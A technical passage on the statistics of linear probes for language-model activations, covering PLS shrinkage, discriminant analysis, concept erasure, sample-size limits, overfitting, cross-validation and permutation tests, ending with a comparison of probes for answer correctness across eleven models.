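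| Method | Factor, high-variance direction | Factor, low-variance direction | R² on the four statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, or PLS with K = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| PCR with one direction | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Ridge, λ = 20 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ridge, λ = 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| PLS with K = 1 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

PLS with one component inflates the least-squares coefficient of the high-variance direction by 71%. Ridge and PCR multiply each least-squares coefficient by a factor that never exceeds 1. The one-component PLS factor is vᵢ/θ₁, where vᵢ is the variance along direction i and θ₁ is a weighted average of these variances. The factor is therefore above 1 for directions with more variance than this average and below 1 for those with less. The component has a single slope, so PLS cannot correct one direction without changing the other.

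The factors for the lowest-variance directions are always below 1. Foschi (2025), in *The geometry of PLS shrinkages*, proves that with K components, the factors cross 1 exactly K times as the variance rises. The factor for the highest-variance direction is therefore above 1 when K is odd and below 1 when K is even. *A unified framework for the study of the PLS estimator's properties* (2014) also derives this oscillation. These results apply until PLS reaches the least-squares solution, where every factor is 1.

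Factors can also be negative, which reverses the sign of a coefficient. Suppose that three principal directions have v = 10, 2 and 1, and that the label's covariance with the first is a tenth of its covariance with each of the other two. PLS with two components then gives the first direction a factor of about −2.1. Two components are too few to fit all three directions, so PLS fits the first one poorly because it matters least for the label.

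Butler and Denham (2000) concluded in *The peculiar shrinkage properties of partial least squares regression* that PLS has undesirable properties. Lingjaerde and Christophersen (2000) analysed the pattern in detail in *Shrinkage Structure of Partial Least Squares* and compared it with those of PCR and ridge regression. Despite this inflation, PLS shrinks the least-squares estimates overall, as Goutis (1996) had already proved in *Partial least squares algorithm yields shrinkage estimators*. In the example, the coefficient vector has length 0.2 with one PLS component and 1.41 under least squares, even though PLS has enlarged one of its two parts.

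It is also unclear how much the inflation harms predictions. If the factors did not depend on the labels, any factor above 1 would increase both the bias and the variance of the estimate. Krämer points out that this argument fails for PLS, where the factor and the least-squares coefficient vary together from sample to sample and their errors can partly cancel. When she capped the size of the factors at 1 in simulations, the error usually fell, but only slightly. On a survey of job satisfaction in 34 departments, the cap lowered the cross-validated error with two components from 0.2747 to 0.2698. Such small gains hardly seem to justify capping for a probe. Björkström (2007), in *Krylov sequences as a tool for analysing iterated regression algorithms*, found the same alternation in other regression methods.

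Because of this inflation, a one-component probe relies more heavily than least squares does on whatever varies most between texts, such as topic or length. If these properties shift between the training data and later use, the probe's scores will shift too, which makes them less trustworthy.

### Discriminant analysis and logistic regression

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the direction along which the class averages lie far apart relative to the spread within each class. If S is the within-class covariance matrix and has an inverse, the direction is

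S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Sadeghi and Becker note that no score has a higher AUC than LDA's if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. When there are enough examples for the covariance matrix S to have an inverse, LDA gives the same direction as least squares on the class labels, which is also the direction PLS gives when it uses all its components. The version of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe that corrects for covariance is equivalent to LDA.

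Researchers usually stabilise LDA by adding αI to S before inverting it. This gives the same probe direction as ridge regression on yes-or-no labels with a matching penalty. The total covariance of the activations differs from S only by a multiple of (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)′, and that term changes the length of the solution but not its direction.

With fewer examples than coordinates, S has no inverse, so people commonly use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts S only along directions that have variance. Jung warns that the result no longer maximises the criterion that defines LDA. The pseudo-inverse does badly on the four statements. Within each class only the topic varies, and it moves both coordinates equally. The pseudo-inverse keeps only this direction and returns (1, 1), whose scores, a + b = y + 4z, mostly reflect the topic. As its penalty shrinks to zero, regularised LDA instead returns (1,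 −1), the direction with no within-class variance, and its scores match the labels perfectly.

Logistic regression passes the weighted sum through a curve that turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d)))

Logistic regression fits the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a ridge-type penalty on the squared coefficients. If the penalty is very strong but doesn't apply to the intercept b₀, all the predicted probabilities stay near the average label. The coefficients are then approximately a small multiple of X′y, so logistic regression also gives approximately the difference-of-means direction in this limit.

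As the penalty on logistic regression approaches zero, the coefficients grow without limit if a linear boundary can separate the classes, as it nearly always can with 100 examples and 4,096 coordinates. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training examples. Only those nearest examples determine the boundary, whereas every example contributes to the least-squares solution. With normally distributed classes of equal covariance and unlimited data, however, logistic regression and LDA have the same direction.

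The choice of loss often matters less than how far the probe's direction is from the difference of means. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that LDA closely tracked logistic regression with 400 training examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, found that logistic regression and a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin, gave almost identical directions. Their cosine similarity with the difference of means was only moderate, mostly below 0.7 on one data set and around 0.5 on the other. A probe further from the difference of means may predict better without being better for changing the model's behaviour.

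### When no linear probe can succeed

PLS finds no first component if X′y = 0, meaning that no coordinate covaries with the label. It might seem that a cleverer linear method could still find something. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, that none can. For a yes-or-no concept, these conditions are equivalent:

- Every coordinate has zero covariance with the label.
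- Both classes have the same average activation.
- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

If two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor has a lower expected squared error or logistic loss than the best constant guess. Both losses are convex, so the loss at an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Replacing each prediction with the average for its class therefore cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear and the average activations are equal, the average prediction is the same for both classes, so this replacement gives a constant guess.

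If the two classes have different mean activations, μ₀ and μ₁, a linear probe can beat the best constant guess. Both the squared error and the logistic loss fall when the probe adds a small multiple of the score along μ₁ − μ₀, which is the direction of the first PLS component.

Every coordinate must have zero covariance with the label. In the four-statement example, b did not covary with the label but was still useful because a did.

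The theorem applies only to expected loss on the distribution for which the covariance is zero. In a finite sample, X′y is almost never exactly zero, even with random labels, so finding a first component is not evidence of a concept. The theorem also does not cover accuracy or AUC. For example, if four positive examples score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and every negative example scores 0, both classes have a mean score of zero, but the AUC is 0.75.

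*LEACE* also gives the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the covariance zero. For a single label, the edit measures the concept with the least-squares direction and subtracts it along the difference of means, which are the two ends of the PLS path. In the example, the measurement is a − b = y, and subtracting y from a turns each activation into (2z, 2z), which removes the truth but keeps the topic. Removing the direction (1, 0) would also erase the truth, but it would delete the topic from a as well and change the activations five times as much in mean squared distance.

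Lee and colleagues make a common argument in probing research. They removed the difference of means from their activations, found that their probe's AUC fell to 0.499, and concluded that this direction is necessary for detection. The direction is necessary, but removing it makes the class averages equal, which defeats linear probes for any yes-or-no concept, however many directions the concept involves. The drop in AUC therefore cannot show that the concept is one-dimensional.

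### Standardise, compress, then classify

A common recipe in 2026 is to standardise the activations, reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA), and fit a logistic regression to the components. This is principal component regression (PCR) with a different final loss. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used 16 principal components for 784 questions and 2,048 coordinates, and fitted the scaling and PCA only on the training part of each cross-validation split. Yao and colleagues used 64 components, reasoning that a few directions hold most of the variation relevant to a task and that compression reduces noise.

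Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used the recipe with 512 components on a much larger set of 15,090 responses. They explain that a penalty on squared coefficients applies equally to all coefficients, so without standardising, it would constrain high-variance coordinates too little. Their tests also suggest that PCA is not essential. Tuning the penalty on all coordinates worked slightly better than PCA with the default penalty, so tuning and PCA are largely substitutes. They kept PCA because it needed no search.

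PCA ignores the labels, so it cannot overfit them, and a researcher can fit it on thousands of unlabelled texts. PLS uses the same labels to build its components and to fit the slopes, a problem that Jung calls double-dipping. A researcher must therefore repeat both steps within each cross-validation fold. However, Björkström proves that a wide class of regression methods, including PLS, has an R² on the training data at least as high as that of principal component regression (PCR) with the same number of components.

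Because PCA ignores the labels, it may discard a weak concept. Suppose that two equally large classes differ by Δ along some principal direction, and the variance within each class along it is σ². The total variance along this direction is then σ² + Δ²/4. If the class averages lie four within-class standard deviations apart, normally distributed scores would have an AUC of 0.998, but the total variance would be only 5σ². If all 16 directions that PCA keeps have more variance than that, PCA drops this direction and the classifier cannot use it. Standardising the coordinates does not prevent this, because a direction that combines many coordinates can still have low variance.

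How often this happens depends on the concept. Lee and colleagues found that the difference of means for hallucination accounts for under 3% of the total variance, but an average direction among some 4,000 would account for only 0.025%, so PCA may well retain much of it. Kazei compared refusals with wrong answers and found that the difference of means lay almost entirely within the plane of the first two principal components. The logistic probe's direction was 63° away from the difference of means and mostly outside that plane. Keeping only those two components would have preserved the distance between the averages but lost much of what the probe used to separate individual examples.

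PLS can keep a concept that PCA discards, but its first component may still miss it. For example, if a concept coordinate equals the label, −1 or 1, and an unrelated topic coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, PCA with one component keeps the topic and loses the concept. With unlimited data, PLS puts all its weight on the concept. In a sample of n examples, the topic's chance covariance with the label is typically about 10/√n, compared with 1 for the concept. With 25 examples that is about 2, so the first PLS component would consist mostly of topic. The concept usually gets the larger weight only with more than about 100 examples. A second PLS component would recover the concept even from the 25 examples, but no classifier could recover it from PCA's single component.

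## What a probe can learn from few labelled examples

For a yes-or-no concept, the first PLS direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. With few labels, the estimates of those averages are imprecise. Each has a small error in every dimension of activation space, and over thousands of dimensions these errors can add up to more than the true difference between the classes.

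### How far off the first direction is

Suppose the two classes are equally common and their true averages lie a distance δ apart. Within each class, activations are normally distributed around the average, independently in each of d directions, with standard deviation σ. The researcher has n labelled examples, half from each class.

The average of n/2 examples has an error with variance 2σ²/n in each direction. The difference between two such averages has twice that, 4σ²/n, so over d directions the squared length of the error is about 4σ²d/n. In a high-dimensional space a random error is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The true difference and the error are therefore roughly the short sides of a right triangle, and the estimated difference is the long side. If θ is the angle between the estimated and the true direction, then

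cos²θ ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4σ²d/n)

Along the estimated direction, the class averages are only δ cos θ apart, while the scatter is still σ. With a threshold halfway between them, the probe's accuracy on new examples is

Φ(δ cos θ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. For δ = 4σ, a probe that knew the true direction would be right 97.7% of the time.

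| Labelled examples | Cosine, noise in 4,096 directions | Accuracy | Cosine, noise in 50 directions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.15 | 62.1% | 0.82 | 94.9% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 72.5% | 0.94 | 97.0% |
| 400 | 0.53 | 85.5% | 0.98 | 97.6% |
| 1,600 | 0.78 | 94.1% | 1.00 | 97.7% |

With noise in all 4,096 directions, 25 labels help the probe only a little. A direction picked at random would typically have a cosine of about 1/64 with the true one and an accuracy of 51%. If the noise is confined to 50 directions, a probe trained on 25 labels does better than one trained on 1,600 labels with noise in all 4,096.

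A probe needs far fewer labels to predict well than to find an interpretable direction. With 400 labels and 4,096 noisy directions, a probe is right about 86% of the time, but its direction is 58° from the true one. Two probes trained on separate sets of 400 labelled statements would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.28.

The distance between the class averages in the training data is a poor estimate of δ. With 25 labels and 4,096 directions, the squared distance is about 16σ² of signal plus 655σ² of noise, so the averages appear to be 26σ apart instead of 4σ. Subtracting the expected noise corrects this on average, but with so few labels the corrected value is typically off by about 15σ², almost as much as the signal.

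### Effective dimension and loud directions

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The formula for the angle still works if V, the total within-class variance summed over all directions, replaces σ²d:

cos²θ ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4V/n)

The number of labels the probe needs depends on the effective dimension of the activations, not on the number of coordinates, which may be far larger. If activations have 4,096 coordinates but nearly all their variance is spread about evenly over 50 directions, the probe behaves as it would in 50 dimensions.

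Even when the effective dimension is low, a probe can be inaccurate if the activations vary much more along one unrelated direction than along the concept. In the case with 50 noisy directions and 25 labels, raising the standard deviation of one unrelated direction, say topic, from σ to 10σ makes the expected angle only moderately worse, with cos²θ falling from 0.67 to 0.40. But the error now lies mainly along topic, where the activations vary most, so it adds a lot of noise to every score. In a typical sample, accuracy drops from 95% to about 61%. A second component could remove much of the topic's influence, as in the four-statement example.

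Castelli, Gannaz and Marteau (2023), in *A non-asymptotic analysis of the single component PLS regression*, prove a bound for numeric labels that contains both effects. They assume that the label is a linear function of the activations plus independent normal noise with variance τ². With high probability, the mean squared error in estimating the noise-free label is at most a bias term plus a constant times

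(τ²/n) × (T/λ) × (ρ/λ)

T is the total variance of the activations, λ is the variance along the true first PLS direction, and ρ is the variance along the leading principal component. The bias term covers what a single component would miss even with unlimited labels. T/λ acts as an effective dimension relative to the concept, and ρ/λ is the penalty for directions with more variance than the PLS direction.

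If all d directions have the same variance, the two ratios multiply to d. Castelli and colleagues remark that nothing can be expected of PLS in that case. If all the variance lies along one direction, the product is 1 and the error is on the order of τ²/n. Lee and colleagues found that their hallucination direction carried just under 3% of the variance. If the leading principal component in such a layer carried 15%, the product would be about 170, which is far below 4,096 but well above the number of labels in many studies.

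The bound holds for any n and d, but its constant is unspecified, so it shows how the error scales but can't be used to calculate how many labels are needed. It also applies to a slightly modified method, which sets all coefficients to zero when the first component is too weak to distinguish from noise.

The same paper describes a sparse version of PLS that sets small weights to zero. Under further conditions, its error grows with s ln(d) instead of d, where s is the number of coordinates that truly covary with the label. For s = 50 and d = 4,096, s ln(d) is about 416. The gain disappears if the concept is spread over most coordinates, as many concepts in language models seem to be.

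### What happens as the dimension grows

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. Classical theory keeps the dimension d fixed while the sample size n grows. That is of little use when d is 4,096 and n is 100, so statisticians have studied what happens when d and n grow together. Their results for PLS look contradictory at first.

Chun and Keleş (2010), in *Sparse partial least squares regression for simultaneous dimension reduction and variable selection*, proved that the PLS coefficients converge to the true ones if d/n goes to zero, but not if d/n approaches a positive constant. They assume a linear relation between label and activations. They also assume that the activations consist of underlying factors, whose strengths approach fixed values, plus independent noise of equal size in every coordinate, and that only a fixed number of principal directions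 covary with the label. Each new coordinate therefore adds noise, while the total signal stays bounded. The formula for cos²θ gives the same result for two classes. With δ = 4σ and d/n = 10, cos²θ stays at 0.29 however many examples there are.

However, Cook and Forzani (2018), in *Big data and partial least-squares prediction*, showed that in some settings the predictions of one-component PLS converge at the usual rate whatever the relation between n and d. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many labels halve it. According to Castelli and colleagues, the central assumption is that the vector of covariances between coordinates and label is a principal direction of the activations. PLS then needs only one component, whereas it needed more for the four statements.

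Cook and Forzani (2019) extended the analysis in *Partial least squares prediction in high-dimensional regression*. If the label and activations are jointly normal and the examples are independent, PLS predictions can converge at the usual rate even when n is far smaller than d. PLS predicts best in "abundant" regressions, where many coordinates carry information about the label, and tends to predict poorly in sparse ones, where few do. *Estimating sufficient reductions of the predictors in abundant high-dimensional regressions* (2012) notes that PLS has been the method of choice for abundant problems. Spectroscopy is a natural example because its absorption bands are broad.

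The results fit together once the signal is allowed to grow. Suppose that every coordinate has the same small gap g between its class averages, so that δ² = dg². Then d cancels from the formula:

cos²θ ≈ g² / (g² + 4σ²/n)

In the abundant case, where the signal grows along with the noise, adding coordinates does not worsen the angle, and accuracy improves because the classes move further apart. Chun and Keleş hold the signal fixed while the noise grows. They also study the coefficients, which are harder to estimate well than the predictions Cook and Forzani study.

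Rotating the activation space can spread a concept from one coordinate across all of them, but it doesn't change the predictions of unscaled PLS. Counting the coordinates that carry a concept therefore doesn't show whether the concept is sparse or abundant in a sense relevant to PLS. How well PLS learns the concept from few labelled examples depends on the size of the signal relative to the total noise and to the highest-variance directions, and a researcher has to measure this for the layer being probed.

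Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, studied classification directly, using the independence rule, which nearly coincides with standardised one-component PLS. With equal classes and uncorrelated noise of equal size, their error bound reduces to the accuracy formula above. They assume normal noise, more coordinates than examples, and a limit on how strongly the coordinates can correlate as a whole. Data like the Tecator spectra would violate that limit. They prove that if (δ/σ)² is small compared with √(d/n), the rule can do no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable in principle. With 25 labels and 4,096 directions, (δ/σ)² is 16 and √(d/n) is 12.8, which is why the probe does only a little better than guessing.

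The bound has an extra term for unequal classes, which can be very large. Suppose a researcher has 20 false statements and 5 true ones, and assigns each new statement to the class with the nearer average. The average of 5 statements is noisier than the average of 20, so it tends to lie further from new statements. The noise adds about 819σ² to the squared distance from the true class and 205σ² to the distance from the false class. The difference, 614σ², is much larger than the 16σ² of signal, so the classifier would call practically every new statement false. The shift is the same for every statement, so it doesn't change the AUC, but the researcher has to set the threshold on separate data.

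One-component PLS can be consistent without converging to the least-squares coefficients. Olive and Zhang (2025), in *One component partial least squares, high dimensional regression, data splitting*, develop large-sample theory for it under much weaker conditions than earlier work, and show that it often estimates a different population model from least squares or the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. More labels bring each method closer to the model it estimates, so the probes may continue to disagree.

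### How many labels a stable direction needs

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use PLS to relate brain scans to batteries of behavioural tests, and they usually want to interpret the weights. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated such data by drawing both sets of variables from a joint normal distribution with a single known association between them. They let the variance of the principal components fall off as a power law and required the true directions to carry at least half the variance of an average component. They asked how many people a study would need for 90% power and at most 10% error in the association, weights, scores and loadings.

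Unlike PLS, which maximises covariance, canonical correlation analysis maximises correlation. For a true correlation of 0.3, it needed about 50 people per variable, and PLS needed more. A typical study in the field had about five people per variable.

The formula for cos²θ gives a similar figure. A weight error of 10% means a cosine of 0.9. If the score along the true direction correlates at 0.3 with a yes-or-no label, reaching that cosine takes about 43 examples per noisy direction. Concepts in language models can need far fewer. At δ = 4σ, the correlation is 0.89, and a cosine of 0.9 takes about 1.07 examples per noisy direction. That is about 4,400 labels if all 4,096 directions are equally noisy, but only 53 if the noise is confined to 50 of them.

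Helmer and colleagues also found that PLS weights from different small samples can resemble each other and still be far from the true weights, because they lean towards the first principal component. This can happen with a single label because the random error in X′y has a covariance matrix proportional to that of the activations (a lemma in Castelli and colleagues' paper). Chance errors therefore fall mostly along the directions where the activations vary most, which are the same in every sample.

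Real brain data gave results similar to the simulations. Helmer and colleagues reduced brain and behavioural measures to 100 principal components each and compared the weights from non-overlapping groups of people. With 20,000 people available from the UK Biobank, the weights became almost perfectly stable, but with 948 from the Human Connectome Project, PLS weights reached only intermediate stability. The team also collected 100 canonical correlation analyses from 31 publications and found that the number of people per variable alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83. The strength of the published associations therefore depended largely on how easily each study could overfit.

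A statistically significant component can still be unstable. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* analysed more than 9,000 children aged 9 to 11. The first component linking cortical thickness to a checklist of behavioural problems had p < 0.001 but was not consistently stable or reproducible. The first component linking cortical thickness to cognitive tests was stable and reproducible. Both analyses used the same brain measures, so the difference came from what the researchers were trying to predict.

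PLS can go wrong in other ways when there are many outcomes. Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, study two large tables of measurements that share some structure, where the number of columns in each grows in proportion to n. They prove that PLS detects shared directions better than separate principal component analyses do. But the directions it returns stay skewed even as n and the number of columns grow without limit, and some may reflect structure that belongs to only one of the tables. PLS can also return two components for a single shared direction. Their theory excludes the case of one label, so it is relevant mainly to PLS2 with many outcomes, such as predicting thousands of brain measurements from a language model's activations.

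### Perfect separation of random labels

PLS looks most convincing on its training data when it has the least to go on. Suppose that the labels are coin flips, coded −1 and 1, and that the activations are pure noise with the same variance σ² in all d directions. Ignoring the small effect of centring, the first component gives example i a score proportional to

tᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) yⱼ

which compares the example with every training example and adds up the labels, weighted by similarity. The comparison of xᵢ with itself contributes about dσ²yᵢ. Each of the other n − 1 comparisons averages zero with a variance of dσ⁴. In a high-dimensional space, the example's own label dominates the sum, and the share of the scores' variance that comes from it is

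R² ≈ d² / (d² + (n − 1)d) = d / (d + n − 1)

With d = 4,096 dimensions and n = 20 examples, a single component has a training R² of 0.995 on random labels. A plot of the scores would show two tight clusters about 29 standard deviations apart. With 100 examples, the training R² is still 0.976. On new examples, the probe would have an AUC of 0.5. If the noise were confined to 50 directions, the training R² would be 0.72 with 20 examples and 0.34 with 100, so a low effective dimension also protects against this spurious fit.

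Chemometricians have warned about overfitting in PLS discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) for years, mainly because biologists often publish its score plots. In *Assessment of PLSDA cross validation*, Westerhuis and colleagues (2008) discuss classifying people by their metabolic profiles, with many more variables than people. They say that PLS-DA overfits readily, show that careless validation gives overly optimistic results, and advise against using score plots as evidence that classes differ. Brereton and Lloyd (2014) work through simple examples in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis: taking the magic away* and conclude that PLS-DA has no significant advantage over traditional classifiers, though they still value its weights and loadings for exploring data.

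*So you think you can PLS-DA?* (Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues, 2020) compared how well PLS-DA and PCA picked out the relevant variables in synthetic data, where those variables were known. PCA, which does not use the labels, was often remarkably effective and sometimes beat PLS-DA. One would expect this when the relevant variables also carry much of the variance, because the labels then add little information and some noise.

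The problem persists in recent work. *Co-trimoxazole-induced reproductive toxicity and placental-barrier disruption*, a study of gene activity in mouse placentas, applied PLS-DA with a sample size of four. The two components explained 69.2% and 25.1% of the variance in the labels, or 94% together. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, R² was negative, so the model predicted worse than the average label would have. The paper reports this and treats the genes it singled out as exploratory. Even an exploratory reading may claim too much, because a model that separates random labels also ranks genes.

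### Choosing the number of components

PLS can fit more noise with each component it adds. *PLS: a new statistical insight through the prism of orthogonal polynomials* (2014) attributes this to the method's iterative construction, in which errors made at one step carry over to the next and can grow. *Forecasting with Partial Least Squares*, a paper on economic prediction, finds that forecasts often get worse as components are added, even where large-sample theory supports using more than one.

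The usual way to choose K is to compare cross-validated scores for several values. The highest score is partly luck, so a common alternative is to take the smallest K whose score is within one standard error of the best. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki predicted how pleasant English words are from their word vectors, the cross-validated R² rose only from 0.601 to 0.625 past two components, and rules that favour small models gave K = 2.

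Whatever the rule for choosing K, the score used to choose it cannot also serve as the final result. Nested cross-validation keeps the two scores separate. An outer loop sets aside one group of examples for the final score, and an inner loop runs cross-validation on the remaining examples to choose K. The researcher then refits PLS with that K on all the remaining examples, scores it on the group set aside, and repeats the process for each of the other groups. With five groups in each loop, this takes 30 fits, since one run of PLS at the largest K also gives the solutions for every smaller K.

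*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses this design to predict people's brain responses from the hidden states of a GPT model, which predicts the next token. It scales the data, fits the probe and chooses K using only the training part of each outer fold. Scaling on all the data would leak information from the test examples into training through the columns' standard deviations.

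Probing studies usually also choose a layer, and that choice has to be made inside the inner loop. Suppose a concept is absent from all 32 layers of a model, and a researcher tests a probe on each layer with 50 positive and 50 negative examples. By chance, each probe's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058. If the layers were independent, the highest of the 32 AUCs would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best layer's AUC is still somewhat inflated.

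### Keeping related examples together

Cross-validation assumes that the test examples are new. Probing data sets often break this assumption, because they contain paraphrases of a statement, several answers to one question or many tokens from one text. If one paraphrase is in the training data and another in the test data, a probe can succeed by recognising the statement.

The sum that produced false separation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 statements have random labels, and the probe is trained on one paraphrase of each and tested on a second, whose activation shares half its variance with that of the first. With 4,096 equally noisy directions, the first paraphrase contributes about 2,048σ² to the score of the second, with the correct sign. The other training examples contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 640σ². The probe would therefore predict the random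 labels correctly 99.9% of the time.

The remedy is to assign whole groups to folds, so that all paraphrases of a statement, or all answers to a question, are on the same side of every split. The choice of groups depends on what the probe is claimed to detect. If it is supposed to detect truth on any subject, the researcher should hold out whole subjects, since statements about the same subject, such as cities, have a good deal in common.

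### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels and rerunning a procedure shows what score it would give if there were no signal. Westerhuis and colleagues combined such permutations with cross-validation. The researcher reruns the analysis with, say, 999 random shuffles and counts how many score at least as well as the real labels. If none does, the p-value is 1/1,000. For each shuffle, the researcher must repeat every step that uses the labels, including the choice of K and of the layer.

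Repeating a full cross-validation for a thousand label shuffles is slow, so Lenartowicz and Plisiecki use a faster method for one-component PLS. They draw a set of random half-and-half splits once and reuse it for every shuffle. For each split, they fit PLS on one half and correlate its predictions for the other half with that half's labels. They then average the correlations across splits after a standard transformation. Since X′y is linear in the labels, two matrix products per split give the results for all the shuffles without refitting. On word vectors for 400 to 13,365 words, this took 7.5 to 15 times as long as their fastest approximate test, while permutations with full cross-validation took 115 to 125 times as long.

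The approximate test replaces the shuffling with a formula that corrects for the overlap between splits. It is recommended only with at least 25 examples and a stable rank of at least 3, which rules out the Tecator spectra. An ordinary t-test, which leaves out the correction and treats the overlapping splits as independent, does worse. On Tecator data with no signal, it falsely detected one 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

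The permutation test also works for other probes. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki ran it on a ridge probe and on a version of PCA that uses the labels, with word vectors and meat spectra, and the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% and 10%. The test assumes that the examples are independent. If the data contain paraphrases, shuffling the labels one by one can give two versions of the same statement different labels. The shuffled probes then lose the accuracy that the real probe gains from being tested on paraphrases of its training statements, so the leak would show up as a signal. Shuffling labels between whole groups of paraphrases avoids this, provided that all the examples in a group share a label.

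### Checking the direction itself

A probe that passes these tests has some predictive power, but its direction may still be far from the true one. To check this, one can refit the probe on different data and measure the cosine between the two directions.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to check whether a probe's direction is stable. They draw n examples from their data with replacement, refit the probe, and repeat. But two bootstrap samples share many examples, and with few labels in a high-dimensional space, this overlap alone makes the fitted directions similar. If the labels are random and the noise is equal in all directions, the expected cosine between two fitted directions is about 0.5. A bootstrap cosine of 0.5 is therefore no evidence of stability, and researchers need to compare any bootstrap cosine with the one they get from shuffled labels.

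Splitting the data into two halves without overlap gives a cleaner measure, because the errors of the two halves are independent. If c is the average cosine between the halves over many splits, the formula for cos²θ implies that the direction fitted on all n examples satisfies

cos²θ ≈ 2c / (1 + c)

For the earlier case of 400 labels and 4,096 directions, the probes fitted to the two halves would have an average cosine of 0.16, which gives a cos²θ of 0.28, as in the direct calculation. The researcher should keep the signs of the cosines when averaging. If one direction dominates the activations, probes fitted to noise tend to point along it with either sign, and absolute values would make them look stable.

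Halves of one data set also share its flaws. If the false statements all mention rarer place names, the probes fitted to the two halves will both find the direction for rare names, so their directions will be very similar.

### Scarce labels and ordinary probes

A researcher with few labels probably gains most by ruling out directions without using labels. If the noise is equal in all 4,096 directions, as before, but she has reason to consider only 50 of them, which contain 80% of the squared distance between the class averages, then with 25 labels the difference of means within those 50 directions classifies correctly about 92% of the time, despite losing a fifth of the signal. In the full space, it does so 62% of the time. The leading principal components can serve as the smaller set of directions if they contain most of the concept.

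*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested probes that use features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If those features match human concepts, a probe that chooses among them should need fewer labels. The paper compared these probes with ordinary ones, including logistic regression and PCA regression, under scarce labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. The autoencoder probes won on some data sets, but adding them to the ordinary probes available to a selection procedure did not consistently improve its results.

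When labels are scarce, PLS therefore has to beat two baselines, PCA regression and a well-tuned logistic regression. Whether it does in a language model depends on how much of the variance in a given layer's activations the concept accounts for. This can't be derived from the formulas, so the methods have to be compared on real activations with varying numbers of labels.

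## A comparison on the correctness of answers in eleven language models

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used PLS to count the dimensions of activation space that separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They tested eleven open language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The latest version of the paper adds two models to the original nine and narrows some of the claims.

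The questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each paired with a correct and an incorrect answer. The model processes a question followed by one of these two answers instead of writing its own (teacher forcing), and the researchers record the activation at the last token. The correct and incorrect classes contain the same questions, so a probe cannot separate them by topic.

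Cho and colleagues kept both answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold and fitted the scaling and PLS only on the training folds, which avoids the most common forms of data leakage. They then trained a logistic regression on the PLS scores.

### Difference of means and discriminant analysis

The table shows the AUC of several probes on nine of the models. The last column is for a logistic regression on all coordinates, with a penalty on squared coefficients.

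| Model | Coordinates | LDA | PLS, K = 1 | PLS, K = 5 | PLS, K = 8 | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.549 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0.583 | 0.736 | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.613 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.730 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.765 | 0.864 | 0.911 | 0.910 | 0.93 |
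| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.734 | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.873 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.924 | 0.919 | 0.92 |

On GPT-2, the difference of means on unscaled activations had an AUC of 0.469, compared with 0.719 for one-component PLS. One-component PLS is the difference of means, so only the scaling of the columns can explain the gap. A few GPT-2 coordinates have very large values and dominate the unscaled difference. When Cho and colleagues standardised the coordinates for both methods, the two AUCs agreed to three decimal places on all nine models. Scaling matters much less on Qwen2-7B, where it raises the AUC from 0.833 to 0.842.

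Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) did worse than five-component PLS on every model, by 0.08 to 0.22. Cho and colleagues suggest that LDA is sensitive to differences between the covariances of the two classes. They also point out that LDA gives only one direction for a yes-or-no label, but this cannot explain the gap, because a linear classifier on five PLS scores also amounts to a single direction in the original activations.

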